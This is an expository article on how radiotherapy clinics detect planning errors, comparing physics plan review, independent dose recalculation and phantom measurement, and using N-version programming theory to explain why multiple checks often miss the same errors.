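Suppose the planner in the wedge example tells a colleague, "It should come to about 364." The colleague uses separate tables, works from the machine settings and gets 255. Looking for a mistake, the colleague notices that a wedge factor of 0.70 would give 364, assumes the wedge was left out of the settings by accident, and signs. The method, data and person were all separate, and the checker began with the right inputs, but then rejected them because they didn't give the planner's answer. Something similar may have happened in Edinburgh, where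 the dose entered in RadCalc changed before the figures agreed. A checker should record a result before seeing the planner's, and settle any difference from the source documents. Knowing the expected answer does less harm when software does the calculation, but it can still affect how a person deals with an alarm.

Two programs with separate data files can still share an error, because the files may come from the same measurements. For example, a physicist might measure a beam with a faulty detector and enter the results in both programs. A generic beam model, which describes a typical machine of the same type, would not contain the hospital's measurement errors, but it would also leave out real differences between that hospital's machine and others. Hoffmann and colleagues compared generic models with ones customised to the machine because the choice affects both the action level and the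 workload. The generic model is less accurate, but it could be the better check for a large error in the hospital's data.

The independence of a second check depends on whether the two programs share code, data or assumptions, more than on whether they come from the same company. In the Aarhus comparison, the planning algorithm and Mobius3D both came from Siemens Healthineers. Programs from different companies can also share data if both use the same published tables. A hospital may find it hard to learn what its programs share, which is a good reason to test both against measurements.

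The treatment machine's log files record the position of each leaf during delivery, as measured by the machine's own sensors. Barnes considers the logs useful for checking whether the machine received the right plan, but warns against using them to test the machine itself. If a sensor reads 2 millimetres off, the log will contain the planned position while the leaf is actually 2 millimetres away. Barnes suggests filming the leaves with the machine's built-in imaging panel, which is part of the same machine but separate from the system that controls the leaves.

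Measurement on a phantom can miss errors in the patient's CT scan, even though it involves no second calculation and so seems as independent as a check could be. Staff first have to recalculate the plan for the phantom, which replaces the patient's scan. The measurement then does not repeat an error in the scan, but it does not cover that error either, because the scan is no longer part of what staff are comparing. *Sensitivity and specificity of secondary dose calculation for head and neck treatment* describes a test in which phantom measurements failed to reliably detect errors that researchers had introduced into the tissue densities on patients' scans.

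## How many errors each kind of check finds

A check's independence determines which errors it could find. Researchers have measured how many it actually finds by counting the catches among errors in hospitals' incident records or among errors they planted themselves, called seeded errors. In most results, human reviewers found between a third and two-thirds of the errors. The range for measurements and recalculations is wider, from 2% to almost 90%, largely because researchers tested them on different errors and set different limits for raising an alarm.

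### Physicists and physicians

Gopan, Zeng and colleagues (2016), in *The effectiveness of pretreatment physics plan review for detecting errors*, studied three years of near misses at one institution. A near miss is an error that someone catches before it harms a patient, and all 522 could have been severe or critical. In 166 of them, the error arose after the physics plan review. Of the other 356, the review found or could have found 180 (51%). In 125 of those 180 cases, a physicist reviewed the plan with the error in it (staff had presumably caught the rest earlier). Physicists noticed the error in 47 of those 125 cases (38%).

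Some parts of the review were far more useful than others. Checking the isocentre found, or could have found, 39 of the 180 events, and the figure for comparing the plan with the prescription was 12. When Gopan and colleagues repeated the exercise with 81 events from SAFRON, an international incident-reporting system, coverage rose to 81%. For these events, the most useful task was comparing the beam settings in the information system with those in the plan. So the same review can have quite different coverage in hospitals that make different mistakes.

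Two years later, Gopan, Smith and colleagues (2018), in *Utilizing simulated errors in radiotherapy plans*, tested the review directly. They built six mock charts containing 17 errors, chosen from incident records for frequency and severity. Eight physicists reviewed the charts as they would a real plan, with at least six on each chart. Across 113 opportunities to find an error, the physicists found it 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 58–75%), but the detection rate varied widely between errors.

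| Seeded error | Detection rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---:|---:|
| Wrong isocentre on the reference image | 93% | 70–99% |
| Planned dose differs from prescribed dose | 92% | 67–99% |
| Invalid quality-assurance result | 85% | 58–96% |
| Wrong isocentre in the planning system | 38% | 18–64% |
| Wrong CT dataset | 0% | 0–39% |

Therapists position the patient using the reference image, an X-ray-like picture that software computes from the CT scan. Physicists nearly always noticed a wrong isocentre in this image but usually missed one in the planning system.

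The 0% is uncertain because its interval reaches 39%, which corresponds to six reviews with no catches. If physicists normally spotted a wrong CT dataset 39% of the time, six of them would still all miss it about once in 20 tests. But *Hazard testing to reduce risk in the development of automated planning tools* describes another small test with a similar result, in which researchers removed slices from a patient's CT scan and none of the physicists who reviewed the case noticed.

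The same researchers asked five radiation therapists to approve CT scans with seeded errors. Four caught every error. The fifth named every error aloud and understood the danger, but was distracted and approved all the scans, which brought the average down to 87%. A detection rate can therefore depend on whether researchers count the errors a checker notices or only those that lead the checker to stop the work, a distinction that also mattered in Edinburgh.

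Physicians reviewing one another's plans do no better than physicists. In *A blinded, prospective study of error detection during physician chart rounds*, Talcott, Lincoln and Kelly (2020) inserted fabricated plans with seeded errors into a department's weekly review meetings, without telling the physicians which plans were fabricated. The physicians caught 55% of the plans with clinically significant problems. Reviewers at such meetings spend an average of about 2.7 minutes on each patient's plan, or 7 if the case needs discussion, according to *Validation of a Novel Data-Driven Algorithm to Detect Atypical Prescriptions*.

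Specialists also missed about half of the seeded errors in a test on complex hospital discharge summaries. Targeted Oncology (2026) reported that oncology specialists found an average of 47.8% of the errors. Two AI models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini-high, found 97.8% and 87.8%, while a smaller model that a hospital could run on its own computers found 35.6%. Ranking these reviewers would also require their false-alarm rates, because a reviewer who queries every line will find every error.

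### What software finds after a physicist has approved the plan

Running a checking program over approved plans also shows what reviewers miss. Semeniuk and Wroe (2026), in *Development and evaluation of an automated report‐based chart checking tool*, ran one on 159 approved plans and found at least one error in about 37% of them. Most of the errors were minor, and staff had often scheduled a different type of positioning image from the one the oncologist prescribed. The reviewing physicists had been effective at catching severe errors, such as a wrong dose or number of sessions.

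In a separate batch of 463 plans that no physicist had yet reviewed, the program found errors in about 49%. Comparing this with the 37% for approved plans doesn't show what share of faulty plans the physicists caught, because the batches contained different patients and the program looked for different errors in each. It checked for imaging errors in only some of the unreviewed plans, and it did not check the approved plans for errors in the physician's written directive. The 37% is still good evidence that minor errors survive review in large numbers.

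It also makes it harder to decide what a reviewer should catch. A badly named beam hardly matters if the reviewer's job is to protect the patient, but it might matter if the department relies on consistent names to find the right beam quickly.

### Why incident records and seeded tests disagree

The same kind of review had detection rates of 38% and 67% in the two Gopan studies. There are simpler explanations for the difference than physicists improving between the studies, though that is possible.

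Incident records include only the errors that someone noticed and reported. Suppose that, besides the 125 near misses, another 30 detectable errors passed through the review and nobody noticed them. The true detection rate would then be 47 of 155, or 30%. If physicists instead caught another 30 and corrected them without filing a report, the rate would be 77 of 155, or 50%. Both probably happen, and the records don't show which is more common.

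A seeded test avoids this problem because the researchers know how many errors there are, but the work no longer resembles an ordinary day. The mock charts held almost three errors each, whereas in real reviews a physicist may check several plans before meeting a significant problem, as the AAPM (2024) notes in its report on simulated-error training. Study participants also have a reason to look hard. Talcott and colleagues removed that reason by hiding their false plans among real ones, and their figure was lower than the physicists' 67%. The comparison is loose, since it involves different professionals with less time per plan.

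The detection rate also depends on the mix of errors. It would have been near 93% if every error in the mock charts had been a wrong isocentre on the reference image, and near zero if every error had been a wrong CT scan.

A department can use the two figures to estimate a rough range for how many errors its own reviewers miss. *Errors detected during physics plan review for external beam radiotherapy treatment plans* (Siebert, Hirt and colleagues, 2023) lists 110 errors that one senior physicist in Kiel found in 1,056 plans over 14 months. Of these errors, 41 could have harmed the patient. If the physicist caught 67% of such errors, there were about 61 in total and 20 got through. At 38%, there were about 108 and 67 got through. That would be between 2% and 6% of plans, assuming one error per plan. The range also assumes that Kiel's errors were as easy to find as those in the other studies.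 Almost half of the 41 were a wrong machine angle for a set-up image, which may be easier or harder to spot than a typical error.

### Measurement and recalculation against an outside answer

To judge how well a measurement or recalculation catches bad plans, researchers need another way of knowing which plans were bad. The Imaging and Radiation Oncology Core (IROC), the US audit centre, uses a phantom that imitates part of the body and has detectors inside. Hospitals that want to join certain clinical trials must first scan the phantom, plan a treatment for it and deliver that treatment. IROC then compares the dose in the detectors with the planned dose, and the hospital fails if they differ too much.

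Hospitals also measured the same plan in their usual way, on their own equipment. *Institutional Patient-specific IMRT QA Does Not Predict Unacceptable Plan Delivery* (Kry and colleagues, 2014) compared the two results for 855 irradiations of the head-and-neck phantom between 2003 and 2013. The hospitals' measurements detected between 2% and 18% of the failures, depending on how the researchers interpreted the results. Detection rates for individual measurement methods ranged from 3% to 54%. Tightening the limits alone would not have fixed this, because no limit gave both good sensitivity and good specificity for any of the devices.

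*Independent recalculation outperforms traditional measurement-based IMRT QA methods in detecting unacceptable plans* (Kry, 2018) directly compared hospitals' measurements with recalculation for 337 irradiations. IROC recalculated each plan in Mobius3D with generic beam models, so the check did not inherit errors from the hospital's beam data. Eighteen of the irradiations had failed the audit. The hospitals' measurements had flagged one of these (6%), and the recalculation flagged 13 (72%).

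The 95% confidence intervals, calculated by the method Gopan, Smith and colleagues used, are roughly 1–26% for measurement and 49–88% for recalculation. They don't overlap, so recalculation was almost certainly better at finding these failures, but 18 failures are far too few to support a figure as precise as "12 times better".

The recalculation also flagged more good plans. Researchers can compare two checks fairly, even when one raises more alarms, by using the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which covers every possible alarm limit. This area equals the probability that the check gives a randomly chosen bad plan a worse score than a randomly chosen good one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect check gives 1. Recalculation scored 0.79 and measurement 0.60. Neither check did well on phantom results that were poor but still passed the audit.

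### How far to trust the outside phantom

The audit is more trustworthy than a hospital's own measurement, but it is an imperfect reference because its acceptance criteria have been as loose as 7% in dose or 4 millimetres in position. A plan whose dose is 6% off can pass the audit, and if the hospital's own measurement flags that plan, the flag is counted as a false alarm.

The audit also tests only one phantom and one plan per irradiation, under conditions that differ from an ordinary treatment. *IROC phantoms accurately detect MLC delivery errors* (Edward, Pollard‐Larkin and colleagues, 2025) examined one difference, the size of the dose. Hospitals give the phantom about 6 gray at once, while a typical head-and-neck session delivers 2 gray. The machine's leaves have to move faster for a smaller dose and may be less accurate, so the phantom could miss a fault that affects patients. On an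 older machine, the position error was 17% larger at 2 gray, but the accuracy of the dose changed by less than 1%.

Edward and colleagues then deliberately moved the leaves. Opening a whole bank by 2 millimetres changed the dose to the phantom's tumour by up to 8%, and the detectors measured changes close to those predicted. Random leaf errors changed the dose by less than 3%, too little for a hospital to fail under a 7% limit. The team tested well-maintained machines, so older or neglected ones may do worse.

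The most important limit is that the result depends on the kind of error behind the failed audits. *Dose calculation errors as a component of failing IROC lung and spine* compared hospitals' planning systems with IROC's recalculation, using the dose measured in the phantom as the reference. The recalculation was closer than the planning system to the measured dose in 47% of all spine cases, but in 93% of the failing ones. Failures of this phantom therefore mostly involve planning systems that calculate dose badly, which is the kind of error a recalculation is meant to catch. If the failures had come from badly calibrated collimator leaves, recalculation would look useless, because it assumes that the machine follows the plan.

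Edward and colleagues report that about 8% of head-and-neck irradiations and 17% of spine irradiations currently fail the audit, even though the hospitals know they are being audited and many probably had a reassuring measurement of their own beforehand.

Measurement has a mixed record in other studies. Barnes describes a test in which Lehmann and colleagues sent 17 centres 12 versions of a spine plan without saying which contained deliberate errors. Seven centres passed a total of 17 plans with errors that would have raised the dose to the spinal cord by more than 5%. In six of those plans, from four centres, the increase would have been above 10%. Barnes also cites an earlier review of reported errors, which found that measurement could detect only 1.4% of them.

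However, Barnes cites two studies, by Dunn and colleagues and by Xia and colleagues, in which measurement could detect clinically important errors once physicists set suitable limits. Au and colleagues seeded plans with shifted leaves and rotated beams, and found that Mobius3D and a phantom measurement detected them about equally well. The advantage of recalculation in the audit data, 72% against 6%, is real for errors in dose calculation, but that ratio is unlikely to hold for other errors.

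### What a uniform phantom leaves out

Most of the phantoms hospitals use for their own measurements are uniform plastic, which explains some of the misses. Staff recalculate the plan for the phantom, so the comparison can't reveal errors in the patient's CT scan, outlines or hand-entered tissue densities.

*Sensitivity and specificity of secondary dose calculation* (Wegener, Abu Rashed and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from University Hospital Würzburg. A planner can override the density in part of a scan, for instance to mark an object as metal. The researchers reversed one such override, so that the planning system applied the density to everything except the intended structure. On the phantom, 91.9% of points agreed, just above the 91.1% needed to pass. When RadCalc recalculated the dose in the patient's own scan, only 35.7% of points agreed, and one measure of the dose to the tumour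 was off by 46%.

*Stereotactic body radiotherapy to the left lung in right lateral decubitus* describes a recent case in which two checks of the same plan gave conflicting results. When Mobius3D was compared with the planning system, fewer than 1% of points in the visible tumour were within the limits. Following its own policy, the department then measured the plan on a flat array of detectors, and the plan passed comfortably with 98.6% of points in agreement.

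The staff attributed the disagreement to differences in how the two programs handle varying tissue density and model the leaves. The measurement was a fair test of the leaf models, but it could not show which program handled lung density correctly, because the detector array contains no lung. A department that uses measurement to decide between two calculations has to check that the measurement tests what they disagree about.

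The usual summary of a measurement, the share of points that pass, also loses information. *Per-beam, planar IMRT QA passing rates* describes a study that introduced four kinds of dose error into 24 head-and-neck plans, making 96 faulty data sets. When physicists tested each beam separately, the share of points that passed did not predict the dose errors that would matter to the patient. Small disagreements in several beams can add up in one organ, while an obvious disagreement in one beam may fall where it does little harm.

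### Sixty plans in Würzburg

The Würzburg study is especially useful because Wegener and colleagues tested three checks on the same good and bad plans. They took 30 clinical plans for head-and-neck cancer and made 30 altered versions with one error each. Eleven had density errors or left part of the body out of the calculation. In eight, the planning system calculated the dose for the wrong type of beam. The other 11 had a flawed beam model, mostly with subtle errors like those a hospital might make by measuring small beams with an unsuitable detector.

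An altered plan counted as bad if it changed at least one of 15 dose figures for the tumour areas and nearby organs by 2% or more. Half of the bad plans changed a tumour figure by more than 5%, and six affected only the organs.

The first two checks used RadCalc, which has a different type of algorithm from the planning system's. In one, the researchers compared the dose maps by gamma index, at 2% and 2 millimetres. In the other, they looked at the largest change in the dose figures for the tumour areas. The third check was a measurement on a phantom, which they also judged by gamma index. For each check, they chose the alarm limit that best separated the good plans from the bad.

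| Check | Bad plans missed, of 30 | Good plans flagged, of 30 | Errors it mainly missed |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| RadCalc, gamma index | 16 | 1 | Beam-model errors of all kinds, some density errors |
| RadCalc, dose to tumour areas | 4 | 9 | Beam-model errors affecting small fields and beam edges |
| Phantom measurement, gamma index | 7 | 9 | Density errors, some beam-model errors |

No check caught every error. The first two rows use the same program and the same recalculated doses, but one comparison method missed four times as many bad plans as the other. The results therefore depend on which numbers the hospital chooses to compare, as well as on the program it buys.

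The phantom check's figure overstates how well it detects errors. Eleven of the bad plans had errors that vanish when staff copy the plan to the phantom, but the check missed only seven bad plans. It must have flagged at least four of those 11 for reasons unrelated to the planted error, just as it flagged nine good plans. The table counts these bad plans as caught. In a clinic, a physicist who investigated the alarm might find a harmless quirk of the measurement, clear the plan, and miss the real error.

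Luck also helped RadCalc catch the density errors. The program does not recognise a reversed density instruction, so its results differ from the planning system's whenever a planner uses one. This difference exposed the errors here, but it would presumably also trigger an alarm if the planner had reversed the instruction for a good reason.

The area under the ROC curve was 0.86 for RadCalc's tumour doses and 0.80 for the phantom, each with a standard uncertainty of 0.05 or 0.06. This difference could easily be due to chance, and it is much smaller than the difference in the IROC data.

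Wegener and colleagues chose the limits using the same 60 plans, which tends to make a check look better than it will be on new ones. They then tried the limits on seven new plans and seven altered copies. Of the seven altered copies, RadCalc's gamma comparison missed five, its tumour-dose comparison missed one, and the phantom missed three. The three checks ranked in the same order as before, but seven plans are too few to estimate the miss rates precisely.

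### When bad plans are rare

Half of the plans in the Würzburg test were bad, which is nothing like a hospital's normal work. Suppose instead that 1 plan in 100 is bad, and a department uses the tumour-dose comparison on 10,000 plans. The check missed 4 of 30 bad plans, so it should flag 26 of every 30, or about 87 of the 100 bad ones. It flagged 9 of 30 good plans, so it should also flag 30% of the 9,900 good ones, or 2,970. The share of alarms that are real is:

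87 ÷ (87 + 2,970) = 0.028, or about 3%

The check would raise 34 false alarms for every real one. But only 13 of the 6,943 plans that passed would be bad, so a pass would lower the chance that a plan was bad from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 530.

The same calculation for all three checks gives a surprising order.

| Check | Bad plans flagged, of 100 | Good plans flagged, of 9,900 | Alarms that are real |
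|---|---:|---:|---:|
| RadCalc, gamma index | 47 | 330 | 12% |
| RadCalc, dose to tumour areas | 87 | 2,970 | 3% |
| Phantom measurement, gamma index | 77 | 2,970 | 3% |

The check that missed more than half of the bad plans has the highest share of real alarms, because when almost all plans are good, the false-alarm rate affects that share much more than the detection rate does. But its share, 12%, is based on a single false alarm among 30 good plans. The true false-alarm rate could plausibly be as high as 17%, in which case the share for this check would also be only about 3%.

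A department could set different limits. The researchers' method gives one percentage point of sensitivity the same weight as one of specificity. With 99 good plans for every bad one, this treats one missed bad plan as being as serious as 99 false alarms. That may be too few false alarms to accept for catching an error that could double a patient's dose, but it seems far too many for catching a 2% change in the dose to a salivary gland. A department that loosened the limits would miss more of the small errors but could still catch the dangerous ones.

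Hospitals appear to have far fewer alarms in practice. *Evidence-based design of a patient-specific quality assurance program* (Decabooter and Nijsten, 2026) reviewed five years of results from the Maastro clinic in Maastricht, covering 18,558 plans. Recalculation flagged 239 of them (1.3%). By the paper's definition, 137 of those alarms (57%) were real and 102 were false. At the Würzburg false-alarm rate, the clinic would have had about 5,500 false alarms.

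The 57% is encouraging, but it depends on a generous definition of a real alarm. In 98 of the 137 cases, the cause was a known weakness in how the planning system calculates dose in bone, lung or very small fields. The other 39 were true omissions, in which the planner's calculation left out the device that keeps the patient still, and the clinic changed its procedure as a result. The recalculation was useful in both situations, though mostly for detecting a software limitation that applied to many patients.

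These records don't show how many bad plans the recalculation passed. It caught 137 plans with such faults at the Maastro clinic, which would be all of them if there were no others, but only 14% if there were 1,000. Decabooter and Nijsten note that their recalculation used the same beam measurements as the planning system, so it would have repeated any error in them. The clinic's separate measurements with an imaging panel could have exposed such an error, but revealed none.

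### Testing a check on plans known to be bad

Measuring a check's detection rate requires running it on plans that are known to be bad. Much of the research on recalculation programs uses sound plans instead. Barnes summarises dozens of studies, most of which compare a program's results on such plans with measurements or with a planning system's results. In a typical example, a program recalculated 30 prostate plans and at least 96% of points agreed in every one. This is good evidence that the program will raise few false alarms, but no evidence that it finds errors, because a program that copied the planning system's answer would agree at 100% of points and never catch anything.

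Hospitals' experience has the same limitation. In a recent UK survey that Barnes cites, 23% of respondents had never changed a plan because of a measurement. Their plans may all have been sound, or their measurements may have missed the bad ones, and only a test with known errors could show which.

Kowatsch and colleagues, whose study Barnes also describes, ran a larger test of this kind. They took 190 clinical plans and made 190 copies with dose errors of 1.5–2.5%, then used the results to set the alarm limit for another recalculation program at 2% and 1 millimetre.

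Seeded tests still cover only the errors someone thought to include. New ways of working can lead to new errors, and for *Can physics review catch prescription and PTV margin errors*, Court, Douglas and colleagues (2026) had to build a new set of test cases for plans that software produces automatically from a few typed instructions.

A check's detection rate can depend as much on which errors are tested as on the quality of the check. Wegener and colleagues left out faults in the treatment machine because no recalculation can find them. That was reasonable for their purpose, but their 87% detection rate applies only to the errors they included. If they had added ten plans that failed because of a machine fault, the same program with the same limit would have caught 26 of 40 bad plans, or 65%.

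## What several checks achieve together

Any one check misses many of the errors that reach it, so hospitals use several. The errors that get past the first check are usually harder to find than the others, so the combined miss rate is usually higher than the product of the individual rates. For example, if each check misses 40% of errors when used alone, two together will usually miss more than 16%, and three more than 6%.

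### What fifteen checks could have found

In *Quality control quantification (QCQ)*, Ford, Terezakis and colleagues (2012) worked out which errors a hospital's checks could catch, alone and together. Staff at two academic clinics had reported 4,407 incidents between 2007 and 2010, none of which harmed a patient. The researchers graded each incident's potential harm on a scale from the French Nuclear Safety Authority. They then took the 292 most serious incidents and 30 randomly chosen minor ones, and decided which of 15 common checks could have detected each.

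The physics plan review could have detected 63% of the serious incidents, and every other check less than half. A combination of seven checks reached 97%, and adding more did not raise the figure. Ford and colleagues give the number as seven but name eight:

- physics plan review
- physician's plan review
- weekly physics chart check
- checklists
- a pause by the therapists before they start the beam (a timeout)
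- X-ray images of the treatment field (port films)
- a check of the distance from the radiation source to the skin
- in vivo portal dosimetry, which uses the machine's imaging panel to measure the dose during treatment

Measuring an IMRT plan on a phantom before treatment added little. The serious incidents were detectable by 4.0 checks on average, with a standard deviation of 2.3, so some were probably detectable by only one or two.

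The 97% is the share of errors that the combined checks could detect if staff performed every check perfectly. Ford said at a 2011 meeting that a checklist helps "assuming it's used consistently correctly, which it often isn't", as Health Imaging reported in *AAPM: Five steps to safer radiation therapy*. Ford also said that fewer than 1% of clinics used portal dosimetry, so hardly any had the full combination. Even so, *Development and validation of a checklist*, a later study of plan review, cites the 97% as the share of errors that the checks actually detected.

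Coverage figures also depend on the incidents and on the people judging them. *A Quantification of the Effectiveness of Standard QA Measures at Preventing Errors* (2011), an earlier analysis of 250 near misses by Ford, Terezakis and colleagues, put coverage at 83% for portal dosimetry and 53% for port films. In the full paper, both are below 50%. Both analyses used incidents that someone had noticed and reported, which probably makes the checks look better than they are.

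### From coverage to detection

To see how imperfect checking affects the 97%, suppose there are 100 serious errors, with the invented distribution shown in the table below. Gopan and colleagues found detection rates of 38% and 67% for physics plan review, and this example applies those rates to every check.

| Checks that could find the error | Errors | Missed at a 38% detection rate | Missed at a 67% detection rate |
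|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 3 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 1 | 20 | 12.4 | 6.6 |
| 2 | 25 | 9.6 | 2.7 |
| 3 | 25 | 6.0 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 27 | 4.0 | 0.3 |
| Total | 100 | 35 | 14 |

With 97% coverage, the checks together find 65% of the errors at the lower rate and 86% at the higher one. Most of the errors they miss are ones that only one or two checks could have found.

This also changes how to interpret the plateau at seven checks. An eighth check may not be able to detect any new errors, but it may still catch some that the others could have detected but missed. At the lower rate, a second check capable of detecting an error cuts the probability of missing it from 62% to 38%. A phantom measurement would rarely help in this way, because it could detect almost none of the errors in the 2011 analysis.

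The table still assumes that a miss by one check says nothing about whether the next will miss the same error.

### Two checks of the same kind

Let θ(x) be the chance that a check misses error x. If two physicists review the plan separately in the same way, and neither influences the other, the chance that both miss this particular error is θ(x) × θ(x), or θ(x)². Averaging over all errors, written E, gives the share that both miss:

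E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The first term on the right is the product of the two average miss rates. The second is the variance of θ, which measures how much errors differ in how hard they are to find. The variance is zero only if every error is equally hard to find. Otherwise, multiplying the averages underestimates how often two similar checks both miss the same error.

Suppose half of the errors are easy, and a check misses them 5% of the time, while the other half are hard, and it misses them 75% of the time. The average miss rate is 40%. For two such checks, the share missed by both is:

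½ × 0.05² + ½ × 0.75² = 0.28

| Similar checks | Missed, by multiplying averages | Actually missed |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 16% | 28% |
| 3 | 6% | 21% |

The first check finds 60% of the errors. The second check is just as good but finds only 29% of the errors that reach it, because the first has removed nearly all the easy ones and 94% of the remaining errors are hard.

This makes it hard to interpret a second review that finds nothing. In the study by Siebert and colleagues in Kiel, a second physics review found no further errors. *A method for empirically validating FMEA RPN scores* takes this to imply that the first review was perfect, but both reviews may have missed the same errors. Seeded errors could show which explanation is right.

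The formula comes from software engineering. In *N-version programming*, several teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. Engineers hoped that the versions would fail independently. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) showed in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* that even programs written with no contact between the teams tend to fail on the same inputs if some inputs are harder than others. In one of their invented examples, five versions would be enough to bring the failure rate below one in a billion if failures were independent, but seventeen were needed once they allowed for varying difficulty.

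The gap can be much larger when failures are rare. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives an invented example in which a program fails on 0.58% of inputs. Multiplying the failure rates of two versions suggests that both will fail on about 0.003% of inputs. The correct figure is 0.37%, roughly 110 times as high.

A majority vote among several checks can miss more errors than a single check. In the example of easy and hard errors, suppose work stops only if at least two of three similar checks raise an alarm. The chance of missing a hard error rises from 75% to 84%, because two checks that miss it outvote one that catches it. Overall, the three checks miss 43% of errors, compared with 40% for one check. The 21% in the table applies only if any single alarm stops the work until someone explains it.

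### Checks with different weaknesses

Littlewood and Miller (1989) extended the theory to programs that teams write by deliberately different methods. For two kinds of check, A and B, the share of errors that both miss is:

E[θ_A θ_B] = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The last term, the covariance, is positive if the two checks tend to miss the same errors. It is negative if each tends to catch the errors the other misses, and then the share of errors that both miss is smaller than the product of their separate miss rates.

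Suppose check B misses 75% of the errors that are easy for A, but 5% of those that are hard for A. Its average miss rate is also 40%, yet A and B together miss only 0.05 × 0.75, or just under 4%. Doing as well with type A checks alone would take nine of them.

But the second check has to be good at finding the errors that the first misses, not just different from it. A third kind of check, C, might find none of the errors that are easy for A and only 20% of those that are hard for A. A and C together would miss 33% of errors, more than the 28% missed by two checks of type A, even though C's strengths are the opposite of A's.

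Littlewood and colleagues think that nobody can assume a negative covariance in a real system. They found one in data from an experiment with seeded errors, but they call that case contrived. The theory still gives practical guidance. If a team can run five checks, any of which can stop the work, and has three equally good methods, it should spread the checks across the methods as evenly as possible, using two, two and one instead of three, one and one. This rule can fail under majority voting.

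### Twenty-seven programs for one task

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They had 27 students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, each write a program from the same specification. The program reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students worked alone and were told not to discuss the task. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 test cases, so that the tests would not filter out shared faults.

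The researchers then ran every program on the same million random inputs and compared their results with a trusted reference program's. Six programs never failed, and the average failure rate was only 0.07%. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 127 expected if failures were independent, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). Eight programs failed together on two of the inputs.

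Some students made the same subtle mistakes. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is valid in exact mathematics but can give the wrong answer when a computer rounds the numbers. More than one forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. The shared faults occurred in programs from both universities, and the program by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with others.

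Algirdas Avizienis, who had helped to develop N-version programming at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), and three former students attacked the experiment, arguing that the programming had been casual, the task small and the testing inadequate. They also pointed to a UCLA experiment with six programs, in which the teams removed 82 faults before acceptance and only one pair was identical.

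In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson argued that the UCLA researchers had counted identical faults without testing whether the programs failed independently. Different faults can make programs fail on the same input, so finding few identical faults does not show that the programs fail independently. They added that a NASA-led study of 20 programs, which one of the critics had helped run, had found the same lack of independence.

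Knight and Leveson have the stronger case on independence, since the critics offered no test of it. The critics were right that the task was small, though their own task was not much larger. Neither side's evidence shows that extra versions are useless. In Knight and Leveson's data, a majority vote among three programs cut the average failure rate from about 700 per million to 40. Littlewood and colleagues report that every controlled experiment they knew of found some improvement on average, but some groups of three were less reliable than some single programs.

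In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI coding agents in three programming languages. At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Having the programs vote in groups of three reduced the average number of failures per million inputs from 387 to 131.

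More than half of the failures in that average came from one bad program, which any two good programs could outvote. The worst groups of three still failed on 419 inputs, almost as many as the 429 for a single program at the 95th percentile. Voting removed most of the failures that only one program had, but left many of the shared ones. Many of the agents made the same geometrical mistake, using the circle that passes through three points where the task called for the smallest circle that contains them.

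Small differences in how people work may not help much either. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that minor changes in the programming environment would do little to prevent the faults that cause joint failures. In plan review, this suggests that giving a second physicist a different screen layout would achieve less than giving them a different task, such as recalculating the dose from the prescription.

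### When another check is worth its cost

About 40% of the tasks in external-beam radiotherapy are mainly for detecting and fixing errors, according to *Optimizing efficiency and safety in external beam radiotherapy*. Every new check adds time to each plan, including the great majority that have no serious error.

False alarms also add up when any check can stop the work. If seven checks each pass 98% of correct plans and their false alarms are unrelated, together they will stop 13% of correct plans.

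Suppose a department has 10,000 plans, 100 of which contain a serious error, and its existing check misses 40 of these. It is considering a second check that takes 30 minutes per plan and raises a false alarm on 2% of correct plans. As before, half the errors are easy and half are hard.

| Second check | Further errors caught | Staff hours per error caught | False alarms per error caught |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
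| Same kind as the first | 12 | 425 | 17 |
| Strong where the first is weak | 36 | 138 | 5 |

Both options use 5,000 hours and produce about 200 false alarms, which take additional time to investigate. Spending 425 hours to prevent a doubled dose might be reasonable, particularly if the error would affect many patients, but it would be hard to justify for a badly named beam.

Before adding a check, a department needs to know which errors are getting through. Physicists in the exercise by Riegel and colleagues matched high-risk failures to existing checks, which identifies gaps in coverage. Seeded errors can then show which failures the existing checks could catch but often miss. A new check is best tested only on the errors that existing checks miss, because its average detection rate may come mostly from errors the department already catches.

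The department should also compare adding the new check with improving the old one. In the example, if better training or software helped the existing check find half of the hard errors instead of a quarter, its miss rate would fall from 40% to 27.5%. That is slightly better than doing the original check twice, and it would not necessarily add another 30 minutes to every plan.

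## Errors that pass through every layer

Some errors get past all of a hospital's checks even when every reviewer works carefully, and staff catch others only late or by luck. This can happen when the oncologist gives the wrong instructions, staff use the wrong patient's plan or the wrong images, a fact never reaches the chart, or someone leaves out a step. It can also happen when the plan and the check rely on the same wrong data, or when someone changes the plan after the checks.

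### Why each kind survives

Input errors are common among serious incidents. *Common error pathways seen in the RO-ILS data* (2018) analysed the 396 reports that reviewers gave the highest priority in a US incident-reporting system. Staff approved a problematic plan in 99 of them, and in 64 of those (65%) the physician had prescribed the wrong target or dosing pattern.

Pennsylvania DEP's *August 2025 through January 2026 Therapeutic and Diagnostic Machine Medical Reportable Events* (2026), a list of incidents from the state's environmental regulator, includes the case of a patient with a secondary tumour on the penis. The tumour was not visible on a scan in June, so the oncologist outlined it using images from March. At the first of five sessions, a second oncologist found the patient hard to align but went ahead. The next day a third oncologist worked out that the target had missed the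 tumour by 2.5 centimetres. Recalculating the dose would not have caught the error, because the plan treated the outlined area correctly.

A sound plan can also reach the wrong patient. *Implementation of Incident Learning in the Safety and Quality Management of Radiotherapy* describes a hospital where staff treated a patient with the plan of another patient who had the same surname. They found out when the other patient came for treatment that afternoon. Reviewing the plan could not have prevented this, because the plan was right for the person it was made for.

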